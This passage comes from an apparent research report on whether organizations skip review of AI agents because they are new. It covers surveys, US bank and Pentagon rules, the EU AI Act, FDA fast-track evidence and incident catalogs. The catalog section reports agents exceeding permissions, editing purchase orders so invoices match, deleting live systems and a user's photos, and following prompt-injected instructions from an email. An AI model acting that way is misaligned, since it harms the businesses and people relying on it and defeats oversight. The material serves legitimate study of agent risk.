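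Reports conflict on another of Gravitee's figures. According to Gravitee (2026), 47% of agents are not actively monitored. Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'*, reports that organizations monitor or secure 47% of them, and CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) puts the unmonitored share at 53%. Somebody evidently reversed the number, and the unmonitored share is more likely to be 53% because two of the three accounts support it.

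Gravitee extrapolated the 1.5 million in those titles. It multiplied government estimates of 85,250 businesses with at least 250 employees in the two countries by the average of 36.9 agents per business, which gave just over three million, and then took roughly half. This assumes that the executives' companies are typical of all businesses that size, including those with no agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, ran two smaller surveys that asked about unapproved agents. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Of these, 54% reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range that groups companies with one such agent with companies that have 90. According to the alliance's summary, 53% said their agents exceeded their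 intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes".

In January 2026, 418 professionals answered a second survey, which the alliance announced as *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*. In the past year, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents, half of them more than once. This reflects poor control over how agents were introduced, but also successful detection, because a company that never looked for unknown agents would truthfully report none. Among the same respondents, 68% reported conducting permission reviews and 59% reported clearly documenting each agent's purpose. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, however, so an abandoned payments agent might keep its access to the supplier mailbox.

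The most useful of these surveys for judging reviewers is by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), which surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes the results. EMA asked how confident the leaders were that their agents had no more access than they needed, and 94% were at least somewhat confident. It then asked how their organizations actually set agents' access:

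- 32.7% gave each agent only the access its task needed.
- 38.1% gave broad access and reviewed it periodically.
- 7.9% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it.
- Nearly 11% gave the agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it.
- Almost 9% had no consistent process.

If the manufacturer used the fourth method, its payments agent could do anything the accounts manager could, including release money. The gap between 94% and 33% is slightly smaller than it looks, because 45.5% were only "somewhat confident". Some of those with broad access and periodic reviews may also have good reason to be confident.

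In the same survey, 67.8% of respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop an agent deployment. Security concerns were also the leading reason that pilots stalled or companies abandoned them. Similarly, in Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said that security concerns slowed their adoption of agents. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies approve agents with little scrutiny because they are new. EMA's analysts interpreted the delays as a sign that governance starts too late, but a review that stops a deployment is working as intended.

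EMA also found that chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of deployments, while chief security officers did so in 15.8% of organizations. This could matter if labels influence people who see a one-page summary more than people who see the full file. But at GitLab, where a vice-president and the IT department also approve known deficiencies, the security team does the assessment first. EMA's figures show who approves deployments but are weak evidence of what those people read beforehand.

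The consultancy Deloitte asked a vaguer question in a survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organization's AI programme. Of these, 21% said their organization had a mature governance model for agents. The other 79% may have anything from no rules to decent rules they consider unfinished, and a company with two experimental agents may not need a mature model yet.

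### How the figures grow

Companies that sell agent security benefit if buyers think agents are out of control. Zenity and Token Security, which both sell agent security products, paid for the first and second Cloud Security Alliance surveys, respectively, and helped write the questions. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned a third Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), which found that 84% of organizations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents. Gravitee's chief executive told CSO Online that the company began with the hypothesis that businesses had not caught up with agent governance, and that the research "validates that".

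Sponsorship probably has the most influence on which questions people are asked and which answers become headlines. A seller of monitoring software has good reason to ask about unmonitored agents and little reason to ask how many risky deployments the existing review had already stopped. Cequence's survey did produce a figure for stopped deployments, but the headlines used the one for unmonitored agents. This doesn't mean that anyone invented answers, and the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

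Wording has a large effect, which is easiest to see in the questions about incidents:

| Survey | What counts | Share of organizations |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | An agent acted outside its scope and caused measurable harm | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security | At least one agent-related incident | 65% |
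| EMA | An agent acted outside its scope, including near misses | 65% |
| Gravitee | A security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected" | 88% |

The surveys have different samples, so wording can't explain every gap between them. But both EMA figures come from the same 202 people, and including near misses raises the figure from 29% to 65%. (SecureWorld presents the 29% as a share of the 65%, but the 29% with harm and the 36% with near misses add up to 65%, so both must be shares of all respondents.) Gravitee's wording is even looser, because a security chief who briefly suspected that an agent had leaked a file could truthfully say yes.

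People also exaggerate survey findings when they repeat them. Dumbris, writing on the website of a product that controls agents' connections, says that 88% of organizations in Gravitee's survey had "reportable AI security incidents". This omits Gravitee's word "suspected" and adds "reportable", which sounds like a legal term. Zenity's chief executive said that scope violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He apparently counted every respondent except the 8% who said that their agents never exceeded their permissions, including any who had seen it happen once or didn't know.

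Other errors make the figures too low. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey, and a security team can't report an agent it has never found. In EMA's survey, 47% of organizations couldn't reliably list all their agents. So lowering every vendor's figure wouldn't necessarily make it accurate.

### More organizations now assess AI before using it

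*Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that the share of surveyed organizations that said they had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The 64% includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third still had no process.

This looks like review catching up as a technology becomes familiar. If so, the low figure for 2025 may reflect a lack of AI assessment procedures more than a belief that AI deserved special treatment.

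Fading novelty is a less convincing explanation than growing worry, because agents were attracting more attention over this period. The share of respondents who named data leaks through generative AI as their leading concern rose from 22% to 34%, and 87% said AI vulnerabilities were the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. This mildly supports the view that a new technology can make organizations stricter once they notice its dangers.

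The rise probably overstates how much practice changed. The 2026 survey covered 804 executives, academics and other cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries. They are likely to work in organizations that take security seriously, and the mix of respondents may have changed between years. An organization can also have a process that its staff don't always follow. The manufacturer could answer yes because it has a questionnaire for AI suppliers, even though its accounts manager connected the payments agent without telling anyone.

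Gillespie and colleagues, however, found that employees' ratings of how well their organizations supported and governed responsible AI use fell between 2022 and 2024 in nine of the 17 countries compared. In Finland, the share who rated this positively fell from 52% to 41%. Over the same two years, the share of employees whose organization used AI rose from 34% to 71%. Part of the fall may reflect this change in which organizations used AI, since early adopters may have been better prepared than those that followed. The comparison also ends before the rise that the World Economic Forum found.

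### The missing comparison with ordinary software

Hardly any survey compares AI with ordinary software. Gravitee's 14.4% sounds alarming because readers assume the figure for ordinary software would be close to 100%. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites the security company Prompt Security's finding that organizations use an average of 67 AI tools, 90% of them without official approval from IT. Without the same figure for browser plug-ins, file converters and project planners, nobody can tell whether AI is unusual.

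Suppose the manufacturer finds that 14% of its agents had full approval when they went live, and then checks its other recent software subscriptions. If 15% of those had full approval, it has a general problem with review, and calling agents "frontier" technology explains almost none of it. If 70% did, something about agents explains the difference, but that could be their low price, how easily staff can connect them, or the lack of an agreed standard for assessing them, rather than the "frontier" label. A useful comparison would therefore use ordinary software with a similar price and similar access to data.

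The second Cloud Security Alliance survey hints at what such a comparison might find. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and platforms for building on language models (47%), followed by software with built-in automation and developer-created workflows (40% each). In many of these places, staff can set something up without buying anything or asking anyone. Manish Jain of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group similarly told CSO Online that unaccounted-for agents often come from approved tools that let people build software with little programming. A plain script that moved invoices between folders, which nobody would call transformative, could bypass review in the same way.

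### What people say about their motives

Few surveys ask why people skip review, and those that do mostly find the familiar reasons for shadow IT. In a Cybernews survey, only a third of employees said the approved tools fully met their needs. FinTech Global's *Managers turn blind eye to unapproved AI use* reports that 89% acknowledged the risks, so they weren't simply unaware of them. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools.

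Fear of falling behind is the motive closest to novelty framing. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work, and the researchers suggest that this pressure contributes to careless use. They support this with a correlation of 0.31 between feeling strain at work and using AI carelessly. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in careless use between employees, and the strain could just as well come from a heavy workload as from talk about the future.

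Evidence about executives mostly comes from other people describing their priorities. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of chief information security officers, found that 48% of organizations put innovation ahead of security. Only 31% of the security officers felt fully aligned with their executives and board on how much AI risk to accept, and in the US only 12% did. Okta sells identity software, and security officers have their own reasons to feel ignored. However, TechRadar reported that the security company BlackFog found leaders themselves were more likely than junior staff to believe that speed outweighs privacy and security.

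An executive can value speed for reasons unrelated to novelty, such as a competitor's lower prices. A preference for innovation over security might also affect a new warehouse system as much as an AI agent. To detect novelty framing, a survey would have to ask whether respondents think the usual checks are unsuitable for AI because it is new, and none of these surveys did.

Employees who are enthusiastic about AI don't seem to be hostile to rules. In Lenovo's survey, 89% described their feelings about AI with words like "optimistic", "excited" or "inspired", although 63% also had cautious or mixed feelings. According to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, 70% said stricter policies on how employees can use AI would reassure them, so many of the enthusiastic employees must also be comfortable with tighter control.

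## Official rules that exempt, waive or tighten review because a technology is new

Official rules are more direct evidence of novelty framing than surveys, because the officials who draft them sometimes give their reasons. In April 2026, three US bank regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on models, citing the agents' novelty. A Pentagon board can waive checks that slow AI down. Other rules set stricter requirements for AI than for ordinary software.

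### How US banks had to check their models

Banks rely on models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose in a recession. They validate, document and monitor those models through a process called model risk management. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this process in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together.

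Under the 2011 document, a bank that used a model to predict which borrowers would default needed a named owner for the model and a validator who was independent of its developers. The validator checked whether the design made sense and compared the predictions with what borrowers did, and the bank monitored the model while it was in use. The document was formally only guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule, and banks spent heavily on following it.

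On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The law firm Orrick compares the two versions in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Methods that count as models | A broad range, including some based only on mathematical theories | Complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
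| Validation | Detailed procedures, including checks of computer code | The same main parts, described briefly |
| Independence of validators | Separate reporting lines, with attention to how validators are paid | Rigour matters more than organizational structure |
| Status | Guidance that banks treated as an expectation | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

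The new guidance also allows something close to a waiver. Banks generally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it earlier. The agencies then recommend telling the people affected about the model's limitations, and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception applies to any model the guidance covers, however old the technology.

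### The footnote about AI

In a footnote to the definition of a model, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the next sentence, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool that the guidance doesn't cover.

This is the clearest official example of novelty as a reason for an exemption, but it exempts AI from only one set of instructions. A bank that wanted the payments agent would still have to examine the supplier, protect customer data and decide which accounts the agent could use.

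Novelty may not have been the only reason the agencies excluded agents. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and an agent that reads invoices and drafts payments mostly doesn't do that. The agencies could have excluded many agents on this ground without mentioning novelty, much as they excluded simple spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave another reason in a May speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. "Novel" may therefore partly mean "a poor fit" and partly reflect banks' complaints about how supervisors had applied the guidance.

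A separate argument is that the technology is "rapidly evolving." If a technology changes every few months, detailed instructions soon go out of date. That is a good reason to keep guidance short and revise it often, but a weaker reason to write no guidance.

The exclusion also made less difference because the agencies relaxed the guidance for every other model on the same day. A bank that never validates its loan model won't face criticism merely for departing from the new guidance either. The exclusion mainly deprived risk teams of a template they could have used to justify their questions about AI agents.

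### A gap, or no licence for inaction

The American Banker article supports ending a framework that fitted language models badly, but criticizes the agencies for not replacing it. The old guidance assumed individual models with named people responsible for them, but agents often work in chains, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and an error can spread before anyone notices. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor agents, even though the agencies haven't described a good answer.

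American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes the opposite view of the footnote, arguing that banks' existing duties still apply and that the agencies left AI out because no fixed framework could keep pace. Suppliers continually update their models and employees find unplanned uses, so fully validating such a tool before deployment is nearly impossible. The article adds that waiting is also risky because criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software. A bank may be less safe if it can't deploy defensive AI until it passes checks designed for accounting models.

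The article about silence quotes the whole footnote, including the sentence about banks' own governance. The article about unanswered questions instead quotes the OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which states the exclusion twice without that sentence. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that the agencies had exempted more than they had.

The text better supports the argument that banks still have to act. The agencies told banks to choose suitable controls, and another footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. But "your own governance practices" is not a minimum standard. A bank with a capable risk team will probably treat agents much as it did before. At a bank with a weak team, an executive who wants to deploy a payments agent quickly can cite the footnote when an analyst asks for validation, and the analyst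 no longer has a document to cite in reply. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

The power to act against unsafe practices may also be weaker than it sounds. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The policies apply to bank supervision generally, so novelty framing doesn't explain them.

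### What regulators did after excluding AI

The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request creates no new duties, but it collects comments that regulators can use if they decide to write rules. In June it was still only a plan, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). It had still not appeared by December 2 in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which lists the agency's other joint announcements and requests for comment. (Two numbers are missing from the list, but their places in the sequence date them to April or earlier.)

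Examiners did not wait for it before questioning banks about AI. In the June report, sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about suppliers, human oversight and "kill switches" for turning a system off. One source said AI came up in every bank examination. By October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

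The same agencies exempted AI agents from written guidance because the technology was new, but examined banks more closely about AI as it advanced. Novelty therefore appears to have weakened oversight if you look only at the guidance, and strengthened it if you look only at the examinations. The reports about the examinations rely on anonymous sources and describe questions rather than penalties, so they don't show that any bank had to change or stop a deployment.

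State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, went further. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI in September. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a week later, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusions.

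On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers much of what the April guidance left out. By then, an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) defines the new term as everything the old one covered, plus "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. This was almost purely a change of label, since the systems in the banks were the same as before.

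The OCC again calls the technology novel and rapidly evolving, but concludes that examiners should not treat it as a separate category of risk. They should pay more attention to what happens if a system fails than to how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Under this approach, a payments agent that can release money deserves stricter controls than one that prepares payments for a human to release, regardless of how the supplier describes it.

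Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the details. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document its purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it can take and the circumstances in which a human should step in. The bank may also keep a complete inventory of its systems and repeat the assessment after a major change. The word "may" is important here, because the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It does give examiners a written list of questions, a little over six months after the agencies excluded AI, so the exemption left a real gap that the OCC has partly filled. (The OCC notes that it prepared the framework with the help of Super Intelligence, and that a human reviewed it.)

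### The Pentagon's board for removing barriers

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, chose a waiver process rather than an exemption. Its AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 is meant to make the military "AI-first". The law firm Holland & Knight describes the memo's main instructions in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo lists kinds of "blockers" to eliminate, including obstacles in contracting, testing and evaluation, and authorizations to operate, which are officials' formal decisions that a system is secure enough to use. Testing and authorization are two of the main steps in an organizational review.

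The memo also makes suppliers' ability to deliver their latest models for deployment within 30 days of public release a primary criterion in future procurement. Project leaders must report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI, and an office that refuses to share data with a cleared user who has a valid purpose must justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may have their resources adjusted.

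Together, these rules change who has to explain themselves. In an ordinary review, the person who wants the payments agent has to show that it is safe enough. Under the memo, an official who delays an AI project may have to defend the delay to a board whose job is to remove delays. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech three days later that barriers to testing, contracting and authorization "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

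The stated reason is mainly competition. Hegseth argued that speed wins wars, not that AI is too new for testing to make sense. The 30-day criterion, however, makes a model's newness a merit in itself. The department's enthusiasm for speed also predates this memo. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the memo was the Pentagon's third AI acceleration strategy in four years, and the 2023 version also promoted rapid adoption of commercial models.

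There is a decent case for moving faster. AI models improve so quickly that one approved after a year of checks may be well behind what an adversary can use. Some checks are also repetitive, and the department wants offices to accept each other's security authorizations more quickly, which saves months without discarding any evidence. Nor is 30 days always too short. Some ordinary security reviews take no longer, and a new version of a model on an approved platform may need only part of the original testing. But 30 days is more likely to be too short for a system on a classified network that helps to plan attacks.

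The Board can't waive statutes, including Congress's requirement that agencies secure their information systems. But it can waive department policy, which sets much of the detail about how officials test and authorize a system. Hegseth also said the department would use AI securely and within the law.

Critics in procurement law object that the memo treats governance and speed as opposites, so that checks that were once standard become exceptions to negotiate. They also note that the department has been losing experienced purchasing staff through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. Deciding which test an AI system can safely skip takes more expertise than following a checklist. Giving officials more discretion while losing the people best able to use it is therefore risky, even if every waiver is legal.

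Other parts of the memo add to those officials' burden. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", which leaves the government to manage risks that a supplier's restrictions might have prevented. Buyers must also give weight to a model's "objectivity", though the department had not yet developed benchmarks for it when it issued the memo.

This criticism of the process's design is persuasive, but its claim about the results is still a prediction. No public record seems to show how many waivers the Board has granted, for which systems, or whether anyone later completed the missing steps. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on classified networks, which shows that it moved quickly but not which checks, if any, it dropped.

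Later policy repeats the demand for speed and adds some conditions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes a presidential memorandum on AI in national security that calls for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. The memorandum also requires fielded systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for meeting these obligations. The fact sheet predicts that AI will be among the most transformative national security technologies in American history, so a policy can be presented in terms of transformation and still require control. How much protection these requirements give depends on whether anyone has to demonstrate control before deployment, and whether the Board can waive that demonstration.

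### A shorter queue for civilian agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services so that civilian agencies don't each have to start their own assessment from the beginning. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced that it would give priority to certain AI services, mainly conversational tools for everyday use by federal employees.

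To qualify for this priority, a supplier had to meet requirements such as offering single sign-on and access controls based on an employee's role. It still had to pass a security assessment, but under FedRAMP 20x, a new, more automated version that replaces much of the traditional paperwork. FedRAMP designed 20x for cloud services in general, not only for AI.

Reviewing AI services first is neither an exemption nor a waiver, because reviewers can still ask the same questions. It may reduce bypasses, since employees who get an approved chatbot sooner have less reason to use their own. The main drawback is that suppliers of other software wait longer. Priority could still lead to lenient review if assessors feel they have to approve a high-profile AI service by a promised date. A researcher could look for this by comparing the weaknesses assessors accepted in AI services with those they accepted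 in other services.

### Rules that ask more of AI

Some governments have reacted to AI by adding checks. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

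Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and assess its likely effects. It then has to monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the system. Ordinary software that applied fixed rules to the same benefit claims would not have to meet these requirements, so the memorandum is stricter on AI.

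It also lets pilots of limited scale and duration skip the minimum practices, and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, keep track of it and report it to the budget office. People can therefore find out later who dropped a check and why, which is much harder with the Pentagon's board.

The administration that issued the memorandum, with its title about acceleration, later created that board, so officials can evidently want AI quickly and also want it tested. The requirements depend on what an AI system decides, so the payments agent would probably not qualify as high-impact even in a federal agency. A system that decided who received disability payments would qualify, even if it used an older and simpler kind of AI.

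The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach in law. Its "high-risk" category includes AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets public benefits. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, check its data, keep technical documentation, and design it to log its actions and allow human oversight. Organizations that use these systems also have duties, including monitoring them and assigning competent people to oversee them. The manufacturer's payments agent would probably fall outside the category, because matching invoices is not one of the listed uses.

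These duties are not yet in effect. The main group was due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, now start on August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The European delay and the American footnote are different moves, although *Two Regulators Blinked. The Agent Fleet Did Not* treats them as the same. The European Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready, and the EU kept the duties themselves. The US agencies removed AI from guidance and set no date for a replacement. In both cases, companies deployed agents while officials were still deciding what to require.

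The delay shows a weakness of strict rules for new technology. Lawmakers can decide fairly quickly that AI needs extra checks, but engineers may need years to agree on what counts as a sufficient test. Until then, a company that wants to use AI to screen job applicants has to rely on its ordinary review and existing law. The rule could even temporarily weaken review if managers postpone a planned assessment because the legal deadline has moved.

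### What faster approval of drugs can cost

Expedited government processes for AI are too recent to have a measurable safety record, but drug approval has a much longer one. The FDA has several programs that speed up the development and review of drugs for serious conditions, including the "breakthrough" designation used in the label experiments. Some of these programs allow approval on earlier evidence.

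In *Safety related label changes for new drugs after approval in the US*, Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) matched 96 new drugs that the FDA approved through expedited programmes between 1997 and 2016 with comparable drugs approved through the ordinary process. They then counted how often the drugs' FDA-approved labels changed for safety reasons after the drugs went on sale.

The expedited drugs had 38% more safety-related label changes per year on the market than the ordinary drugs. The difference was 48% for the most serious kinds: boxed warnings, which highlight the gravest dangers, and contraindications, which identify patients who should not take the drug. The ordinary drugs also had many label changes, so a full review doesn't find every safety problem.

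Haste is only one possible explanation for why expedited drugs appear more dangerous. These drugs are often for sicker patients, who have more medical problems and may tolerate a drug less well. Their doctors may also monitor them more closely and so find more problems. Matching similar drugs removes some of these differences, but a new cancer drug for patients with no other options is hard to match.

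Drugs tested in smaller trials also tend to get more new warnings later, even if they are no more dangerous, because small trials are more likely to miss rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case, while a trial that gives it to 3,000 has a 95% chance. When faster review is the reason for the small trial, it exposes early patients to a risk they don't know about. But when the disease is so rare that only 300 patients are available, the ordinary process would have had the same problem.

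The study also wasn't designed to weigh these warnings against the benefits of earlier treatment. For someone with a fatal disease, a drug with some unknown side effects may be a much better choice than a two-year wait. A later warning can also be a sign that monitoring works, since a drug that nobody studied after approval would get no new warnings.

The comparison with AI agents mainly helps to separate two kinds of problem. Some failures resemble rare side effects. If an agent misreads one invoice in 10,000, a short trial will probably miss the error however careful the reviewers are, so a fast-track review has to include monitoring after deployment. Excess access can be found without a long trial, because an administrator can see from the settings on the first day that a payments agent is able to change suppliers' bank details. A fast-track review can save time by shortening performance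 testing, with some loss of information, but skipping the permissions check would save perhaps an afternoon.

Mostaghim and colleagues could do their study because the FDA publishes which drugs it expedited and how their labels change. A similar study of military AI would need a list of systems that received waivers, a comparable group that went through full testing, and a record of what later went wrong in both groups.

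## Incident reports from AI agents at work

AI agents have no public safety record like the FDA's for drugs, but two research teams built catalogs of agent incidents in 2026, and several companies have publicly explained particular failures. These accounts cover real harm, which most experiments and surveys don't, but their writers usually explain what the agent did and seldom what anyone checked before deploying it.

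### How researchers collected the incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to search the web for incidents in which a language-model agent took an action that caused harm or served an attacker. (This is Mengxiao Wang, not the Wang who studied fashionable technology.) Six rounds of searching produced 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. For each incident, another AI agent looked for the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own analysis, a security advisory or the victim's account. This step led to corrections in 76 records and turned up two that conflicted with their sources. One was a news story about an AI agent supposedly erasing a season of a Swedish TV series. The broadcaster investigated and concluded that people had made the mistake.

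For a project they call ROGUE-AI, the researchers kept 199 incidents that they could verify and in which the agent's own decision caused the harm. Two language models from different companies labelled each incident separately, and a third settled most disagreements. One of the researchers read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with every label for attacker and root cause. However, when the third model relabelled 72 of the incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same root cause in only 55, so the counts by cause are approximate.

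The table gives those counts, with an invented example for each cause from the manufacturer's payments agent.

| Root cause | Example | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | An email in the supplier mailbox tells the agent to change a bank account, and it does | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | The agent releases a large payment that nobody has to confirm | 27 | 21 |
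| Goal overreach | The agent edits purchase orders so that the invoices match | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | The agent pays the wrong supplier | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent pays invoices during a payment freeze | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes, such as malicious add-ons | A plug-in for reading invoices secretly copies them | 30 | 9 |

Untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, are the most common cause in the full list, largely because researchers demonstrate them so often. Of the 199 incidents, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, and 76 of those are prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Typically, the agent in these incidents did roughly what someone had asked but in the wrong place, or took a drastic step that no one had to approve. For example, Anthropic's coding agent removed the live systems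 of the website DataTalks.Club with a single command.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, relied more on people. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, legal records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a quotation from a source they could open. One person decided the initial labels, and a second checked every record with those labels visible. The check may therefore have caught mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

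In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, meaning a real person or organization suffered a consequence. The registry labels causes differently from ROGUE-AI, but it also contains many failures without an attacker. The full registry has 92 such failures, 87 of which caused real harm.

### Why the counts are not rates

The 24% mostly reflects what people choose to publish. Across the whole registry, only five of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed flaws involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. When Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose from 24% to 40%. They work for a company that sells agent security products, but they warn against reading their figures as failure rates.

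The growth in ROGUE-AI's figures could also mislead, because it isn't adjusted for the number of agents in use. The collection has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026, while the number with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59. The 77 incidents are equivalent to about 92 a year, seven times the 2025 figure. If companies were running seven times as many agents in 2026, each agent was no more likely to cause an incident than before. Neither team knows how many agents were in use, and people may also have become quicker to report what agents do.

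Not all of these incidents happened in workplaces. By subtraction, about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from AI developers' own evaluations. Others happened to private individuals, who have no procurement or security team to review a deployment. One man asked an agent to tidy his wife's computer, and it deleted a folder of her photographs.

The catalogs also miss most incidents. They contain only a few hundred public records, while between 29% and 88% of organizations in the surveys described earlier reported an agent incident, depending on the question's wording. Companies have little reason to announce a mistake that harmed nobody outside the company.

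### What the catalogs record about review

Neither catalog has a field for whether an organization reviewed the agent before using it. ROGUE-AI's six labels cover the setting, the root cause, the attacker, the kind of harm, whether an agent's decision caused it, and whether reproducing it would require training a model. Kumar and colleagues recorded guardrails, such as a confirmation step that might have stopped the agent during the event, but for 390 of the 487 records the sources lacked information on how these controls performed. The registry's field for the agent's access to tools, which a security reviewer would most want to know, is "unknown" in every record.

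Wang and colleagues use the label "unchecked authority" when an agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. This label comes closest to a finding about review, but it would apply whether nobody had reviewed the agent or a committee had reviewed it at length and accepted the risk.

ROGUE-AI offers indirect evidence about what reviewers should look at. The researchers rebuilt 96 of the incidents as simulations and ran five current models in each, with and without the hazard named in the original report as the cause. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Differences between the simulated incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between the models.

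This suggests that a reviewer can learn more by asking which databases and accounts an agent can access than by asking how advanced its model is. The result depends on which models the researchers compared, since some older models were vulnerable to attacks that the newer ones resisted. But it fits the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to handle agents within established security frameworks, because the hazards were often ordinary ones, such as a test that used the live database.

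We have to look at individual cases to find out whether reviewers skipped a check and why. For each case, we ask what review should have covered the agent, whether someone skipped or weakened it, and whether there is evidence that novelty was the reason.

### An employee's sign-up at Vercel

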